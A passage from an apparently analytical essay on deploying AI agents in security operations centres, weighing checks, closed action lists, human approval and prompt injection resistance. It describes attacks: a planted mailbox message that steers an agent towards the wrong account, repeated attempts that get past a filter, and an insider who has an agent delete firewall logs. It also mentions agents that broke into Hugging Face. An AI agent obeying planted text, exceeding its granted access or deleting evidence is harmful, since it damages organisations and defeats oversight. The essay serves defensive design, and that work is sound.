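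For isolations, the reason is that the researchers did not have the organisation's approval logs, so they inferred approval from the tasks that analysts had recorded. If the analysts had isolated a machine, the study treated that isolation as approved. The same records therefore determined both which isolations the verifier kept and which ones counted towards recall, so any isolation that raised recall was also treated as approved.

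This also affects the comparison with people. The analysts' own plans broke no rules in any of the 200 incidents, but the study counted their isolations as approved because the analysts had carried them out. A supervisor might also have approved some of the 466 removed actions. That figure counts proposals with no approval in the available data, so it doesn't measure how many harmful actions were prevented.

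In a live SOC, the verifier couldn't infer approval from the analysts' recorded actions, because the agent writes its plan before those records exist. Unless the company supplies real approvals, the verifier would remove every isolation, including those the analysts would have wanted, and recall would probably fall. Leaving the unapproved actions for an analyst to review avoids this, but the analyst then has to sort good proposals from bad ones. For Claude with the rules in its prompt, 93% of the actions left after removal matched something the analysts had done, compared with 67% if the unapproved actions stayed in.

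The verifier also did little about omissions. Across the 800 plans, the models left out 515 administrator password resets that the analysts had recorded. No rule required these resets, so a plan could satisfy every rule and still leave the intruder with a working password.

### A permitted action against the wrong target

All three designs have a closed list, which prevents an agent from inventing a command but not from taking a permitted action against a real but wrong target. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge in *PocketAgents* that a tool call can be safe in itself and still hit a shared service or the wrong machine.

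Suppose the finance employee's company combines the checks from these studies with the grant for account 20418. The intruder leaves a message in her mailbox that falsely claims he has moved on to the chief executive's account. The table lists five requests the agent might then make and the first check that would stop each one.

| Request | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Erase the finance employee's laptop | The closed list, which has no such action |
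| Disable account "20418; delete all" | The format check, which accepts only an account number |
| Disable account 99999, which the model made up | The check of targets against evidence |
| Disable the chief executive's account | Only the grant, which names a different account |
| Disable account 20418 after mistaking a holiday login for an intruder's | None of them |

The request to disable the chief executive's account uses a permitted action and a valid account number. It would also pass the evidence check, because the planted message mentions him. Even without the message, the agent could pass that check by looking him up in the identity system, since his account would then appear in the results. The check works better in PocketAgents, where the evidence is recorded network traffic and a machine appears in it only if it has communicated. For accounts, the company would have to require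 evidence of suspicious activity, not just a mention or a lookup.

Any such check also has to match different names for the same target. The alert may contain a login name, the identity system an account number, and the EDR tool only the name of a laptop. Barbieri and colleagues expect this matching to be most of the work in turning their after-the-fact check into one that runs before the action. If the company's inventory still lists the employee's old laptop under their name after a colleague has started using it, the agent could isolate the colleague's machine even though the evidence is consistent.

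The company could avoid some of this by not letting the agent name the target. The list could offer "disable the account in this alert" instead of "disable account" followed by a number. The executor would read the number from the alert, which the agent can't edit, so a planted message would have no argument to change. But the agent couldn't propose action on a second account that the intruder has also entered. It would have to report its suspicion to an analyst, who could open a new case.

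It also helps to limit how much an agent can do. Koutidis and colleagues' system restricts how many actions it handles in one cycle and makes the agent wait before repeating an action on the same target. Bilal and colleagues suggest capping the number of users an action may affect. With a cap of one account per case, a manipulated agent could not lock out the whole company, but it could still lock out the chief executive. The company could always require an analyst's decision for a list of protected accounts, which would cover the chief executive but not an ordinary colleague.

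None of these limits helps with the holiday login, where only the diagnosis is wrong. When the employee phones the SOC, an analyst can re-enable her account. If the list had included file deletion and the agent had deleted the files it found suspicious, her call might have come too late to recover them.

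## The argument against direct access to critical systems

The argument against ever giving agents direct access to critical systems is that some mistakes can't be undone. If an agent wrongly disables a finance employee's account, an analyst can re-enable it within seconds, but nobody can bring back the company's backups once an agent has deleted them.

### Direct, mediated and no access

With direct access, an agent's action takes effect without an independent check. The identity system may still check whether the agent's service account is allowed to disable accounts, but not whether the agent should disable a particular account. With mediated access, something outside the agent first compares each request with the task. That can be a fixed rule at a gateway, a rule in the target system or a person.

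An agent with no access has no route to the system, though it may still work with information from it. For example, the backup software could send its nightly results to the SIEM, where the agent could see that last night's backup failed without having a login to the backup software.

Reading counts as an action too. An agent that can open any mailbox without a check has direct access to the mail system, even if it can't change anything there.

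A critical system is one whose misuse can disable, expose or physically harm much of what an organisation runs. Four kinds clearly qualify:

| System | What misuse could do | Why recovery is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Lock everyone out, or make an intruder an administrator | The people who would repair it log in through it |
| Backups | Remove the copies that the company needs after an attack | There may be no other copy |
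| Security tools | Switch off detection, isolate every laptop or delete logs | The company loses the evidence of what happened |
| Industrial controls | Stop a pump or open a valve | Restoring software doesn't repair equipment or heal people |

The mail system arguably belongs on the list as well, since it contains much of what the company would least like to see published.

A SOC agent works mostly in the identity system and the security tools. The company can easily deny it access to the backups, but the agent would be of little use without access to the identity system and the security tools.

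### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent reads text that attackers can influence.
2. No training or filter makes its conduct reliable enough.
3. Some effects on critical systems are large or irreversible.
4. An independent check can bound those effects at acceptable cost.

Therefore an agent should have mediated access to a critical system, or none.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't require a person to approve anything. It also applies to each action separately, so if a premise is false for one action, the argument gives no reason to forbid direct access for that action.

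### Agents that read only numbers

Koutidis and colleagues call a SOC agent's input "hostile by construction", and for an agent that investigates, the first premise is hard to deny.

But a company could build a narrower agent that sees only the number of failed logins, the time and the country, and decides from these whether to disable an account. Planted text could not reach this agent because it would read no free text.

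An attacker can still manipulate the numbers the agent acts on, for example by repeatedly failing to log in as the chief executive until the agent locks the executive out. The person giving the agent its task may also be the attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs updates and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the group allowed to give such orders.

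The argument also depends less on this premise than it seems to. No outsider misled the agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, or the agents in AISI's test. Mistakes and workarounds are enough to make an agent ask for the wrong thing. Hostile text makes this worse because it can let an attacker choose what the agent asks for and when.

### How well current models resist prompt injection

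The second premise was easier to defend in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100 attempts. Competing models did worse.

Results have improved a lot since then. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Opus 5, the test report Anthropic published with the model. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded in 0.2% of cases, and 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report that Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with its own results for many developers' models.

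| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic's system card |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's system card |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
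| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

The system card and the tracker may report results from different attacks, so small differences between rows mean little, though large ones are more informative. Choosing a model carefully can reduce this risk far more than rewording the agent's instructions. The two weakest models in the table are open-weight, so a company can run them on its own computers, which may appeal to a SOC that doesn't want to send its logs to another firm.

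Other results look better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Opus 5.5, its successor, did about as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the attack success rate falls to "~0" when Opus 5 works together with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

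Models can now resist some prompt injection, but that doesn't mean a company can rely on them to do so.

One reason to deny agents direct access is that a model that resists prompt injection in one setting may not resist it in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. Resistance also depends on how the attack arrives. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate is nearly 300 times higher for attacks that arrive in outside content, which is how an intruder would reach a SOC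 agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 129 scenarios produced a success. If each scenario were an independent trial, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20 (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Benchmark attacks also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's newest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained a model to find stronger attacks. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, in tasks that resemble office work. It also claims to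 be the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which seems inconsistent with the 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so its figures need independent confirmation.

Finally, these tests mostly measure whether a model follows hidden instructions. They are weak evidence of how it handles false explanations like the ones Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry. A model that resists injection can still misread a holiday login when nobody is trying to deceive it.

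### Fifty attempts against a filter

Suppose the company adds a filter that catches 94.5% of hostile inputs, the rate that Koutidis and colleagues measured for theirs. An intruder sends 50. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.945 multiplied by itself 50 times:

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − 0.945⁵⁰ ≈ 0.94

A filter that stops nearly 95% of single attempts lets at least one through about 94% of the time when the attempts are repeated. The intruder's chance of getting through at least once passes 50% at the thirteenth attempt.

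The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. If an intruder sends the same text 50 times, the filter will probably give the same verdict each time, so 50 copies are worth little more than one. Real attempts also resemble each other, and some tasks are simply harder to attack. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this matters:

| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
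|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but much too pessimistic for 100. The filter's 94% is therefore better read as a warning about repeated attempts than as a forecast.

However, an intruder who learns from failed attempts can have better odds than the formula gives. Of the 11 hostile inputs that Koutidis and colleagues' filter missed, ten came from a single collection of prompts, of which it caught only 80%. An intruder who used only similar prompts would have an 89% chance of getting at least one past the filter in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), again assuming the attempts are independent.

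An attack that gets past the filter must also work on the agent's model. If the two fail independently, combining the filter's 5.5% miss rate with Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate gives 0.055 × 0.002 = 0.00011, or about one success in 9,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would then be about 0.5%. This is the best case for layered defences, and probably the arithmetic behind claims like Cherny's. But the filter and the agent's model are both language models processing the same text, so an attack subtle enough to get past one may well get past the other.

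A fixed rule produces the same result however many times a request is repeated. If an agent's grant covers only account 20418, every request for the chief executive's account will be denied, whether it is the first or the fiftieth, because the grant doesn't include that account.

"Reliable enough" also depends on what the agent can do. A company might accept a 2% risk that a determined intruder gets one laptop isolated, but not a 2% risk to all its accounts. The second premise is therefore true for some actions and false for others, and the third premise is needed to separate the two.

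### Effects that nobody can reverse

A developer of SOC agents might object that the third premise describes actions their agent doesn't take. The agent can disable accounts and isolate laptops, but an analyst can reverse both.

Analysts can re-enable a single account that an agent disables by mistake, but not if the agent has disabled every account, including their own. An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake, can still reach the system, and can reverse it faster than the harm spreads. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but if it was the only alert about an intruder, nobody will notice that it needs reopening.

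Disclosure can't be reversed, and the deletion of evidence usually can't be either. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends holding every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it, and keeping agents in parts of the network from which they can't write to logs.

The case against direct access is clearest in industrial systems. A wrong containment action in an office loses somebody an hour's work, but Koutidis and colleagues point out that the same kind of mistake in a plant can disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller. Operators might then lose sight of a process that is still running. Cutting the machine off, the usual first step against an intruder, can therefore do more damage than the intruder has done so far.

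Standards for industrial control systems already restrict automated response. According to Koutidis and colleagues, the NIST guide SP 800-82r3 limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted in advance, and the IEC 62443 series applies the same principle to industrial automation. Both rules apply whether a playbook or a language model chooses the action.

Koutidis and colleagues present their closed list of actions as a way to follow these standards, but they haven't tested it in a plant. They also advise using their system with a person in the loop or a delay, because a filter that takes 14 seconds is too slow to run inside a control process.

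### What a check costs in time

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. A check that comes too late helps the intruder, and attackers are getting faster. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in May that attackers build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance, develop tools and analyse stolen data. Google found that intruders now hand over access within 22 seconds, so an analyst who takes ten minutes to approve a request may approve it after the damage is done.

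The 22-second figure measures only the handover between attackers, not how soon anyone reaches the backups. Google's triage agent takes about six minutes, so if an analyst needs another ten, the company responds after 16 minutes instead of six. That delay is a real loss, but smaller than the comparison with 22 seconds implies.

The delay also comes from human approval rather than from checking itself. In PocketAgents, with a fixed gate and no human approval, all the successful blocks came within 76 seconds. An analyst can also give approval in advance, as with account 20418.

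A check can still get in the way of a legitimate action, as the gate in PocketAgents did in four trials. Whether the company should wait for an analyst depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is right about the intruder, L the extra loss from waiting if it is right, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong. Acting at once is better on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

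Suppose waiting costs an average of $5,000 when there is a real intruder, and locking out an ordinary employee for an hour costs $200. The company should act at once whenever the agent is more than about 4% likely to be right. If the agent instead proposes to isolate the server that handles everyone's logins, where a mistake would cost $500,000, it would have to be more than 99% likely to be right, assuming the same cost of waiting.

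These amounts are invented, but they show why one rule for all containment makes little sense. For the laptop or the single account, compulsory approval may do more harm than the agent's mistakes would. One weakness of the formula is that p is usually the agent's own estimate, which an intruder can raise by planting convincing evidence. The company should decide in advance which actions it will use the formula for, and exclude those with a very large C.

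The gateway can also fail or attract attackers, which is another drawback of checking. But an agent with direct access to everything is just as attractive a target, and it constantly reads hostile text.

### Approval fatigue

A second drawback of human approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. SOC analysts already miss real attacks when they face too many false alarms, and a stream of approval requests could easily have the same effect.

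Suppose the company's agent makes 50 tool calls for each of 20 alerts a day, and an analyst has to approve every call. At ten seconds each, the 1,000 approvals take almost three hours, and nobody could judge a mailbox search properly in ten seconds. If the agent asks only before containment, the analyst might see five requests a day. But if one request in 100 is wrong, she sees a wrong one about every 20 days, after approving some 99 correct ones, and may approve it out of habit.

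The tests of PocketAgents, SOCpilot and the system by Koutidis and colleagues did not measure how often analysts would catch a wrong request. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that analysts should refuse.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service. It also recommends choosing thresholds that let routine work continue, and warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult push people towards less governed alternatives. In a SOC, an analyst might run an agent under her own administrator login because the official one keeps interrupting her with questions.

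The joint guidance from Australia and its partners suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person approve high-stakes actions as well. This would reduce the load on analysts, but agreement among agents that run on the same model is weak evidence that an action should be approved.

Fatigue counts against the common assumption that a company can make any action safe by requiring a person to approve it. It doesn't refute the fourth premise, because fatigue doesn't affect fixed rules.

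### Governments, OWASP and vendors

The strictest official position is in the joint guidance of 1 May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US agencies CISA and NSA. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The advice to use agents for low-risk tasks probably describes where organisations should start. Read literally, it would rule out the finance employee's agent, because reading her mail is a sensitive task. The same guidance also recommends human approval before high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never did such work. It recommends phased deployment too, and ties its caution to the current state of security practices, evaluation methods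 and standards.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agentic AI could make cyber defenders much more effective. It still asked for approval points for higher-risk activities and a way to reverse an agent's actions where necessary. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals stricter advice, recommending that a person review, approve and monitor what their agents do.

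American officials disagree about how closely people can supervise AI tools. At a discussion in Washington on 21 October, reported by the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could involve a person at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

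Rojas also said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles, so he isn't defending direct access. The two officials disagree about whether the independent check has to be a person, and Rojas seems to have the stronger case for routine actions. But monitoring only helps if someone can react in time, and the joint guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. For an action such as deleting backups, a report afterwards would come too late to help.

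OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls the underlying problem excessive agency. It lists three causes: an agent may have functions it doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, or too much freedom to act without approval. Requiring human approval addresses only the third. OWASP's list for agentic applications gives the example of an email-summarising agent, which should not have permission to send or delete messages.

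Vendors of SOC agents, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, mostly let their customers decide how much an agent may do without approval. A small company with no night staff may be safer with an agent that acts on its own than with one whose approval requests wait until morning. But the vendor doesn't bear the consequences if the customer chooses badly, and an autonomy setting doesn't replace limits on what the agent can access. MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet, which sells network security products, told the Washington meeting that "you can't expect the model to protect itself". He wants controls outside the model and a kill switch for the staff responsible for each agent.

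### Automatic action where it is narrow and reversible

Most of these parties could accept a compromise between full autonomy and approval of everything, in which an agent's request takes effect automatically if the action is reversible, narrow and time-limited, and otherwise needs a person's approval. OpenAI comes close to this by limiting automated response to pre-approved, well-bounded containment and leaving material or ambiguous incidents to people. The joint guidance likewise recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It adds that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

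"Automatic" here still means mediated. A gateway checks each request against the conditions, but nobody has to click. For the finance employee's company, the result might look like this:

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox named in the alert | Automatic | Narrow, though nobody can reverse a disclosure |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | Automatic for 60 minutes, with a call to the analyst on duty | Reversible and narrow |
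| Disable one ordinary account | Automatic, with the same call | Reversible and narrow |
| Disable an administrator's account | An analyst approves | Could block the recovery |
| Close an alert about a possible intruder | An analyst approves | Reversible, but nobody may notice the mistake |
| Delete mail, logs or backups | No access | Irreversible |
| Change an industrial controller | No access | Possible physical harm |

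The first row is a compromise, because reading cannot be undone. If the company required approval for it, the agent could hardly investigate anything, so the company has to rely entirely on keeping the permission narrow.

Time limits on isolation also need care. If a laptop rejoins the network after 60 minutes because nobody answered the call, the intruder may return with it. If it stays isolated until somebody acts, a mistake made at night could keep it offline until morning. The company could make the choice depend on the machine, and release an ordinary laptop only after a second automatic check finds nothing suspicious.

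Permissions that are narrow in each case can also add up to very broad access across many cases. A password spray may target hundreds of accounts, and each could become its own case with its own permission to disable one account. An intruder who wanted to shut the company down could do so by making every account look compromised. With a limit across all cases, such as five accounts an hour, the sixth request would go to an analyst. This would slow the defence in a real mass break-in, but an analyst should be looking at such an event anyway.

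The joint guidance recommends increasing an agent's independence step by step and reducing it after failures. It is easy to underestimate how much evidence this takes. If the agent has isolated 100 laptops without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3%, by the same reasoning as for the 129 browser scenarios. Lowering that possible error rate to 1% would take about 300 correct isolations in a row.

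Even an agent's long record comes mostly from days when nobody was trying to mislead it. Its cases are typical then, whereas an intruder picks the case in which the agent is most likely to fail. Model developers face a similar problem. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

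A good record can therefore justify letting the agent isolate laptops without waiting for approval, because the company could survive a manipulated agent isolating them, but it can't justify unchecked access to the whole identity system, where a single failure could lock everyone out. When the vendor replaces the model, the company has to start a new record, because the old one describes a different model.
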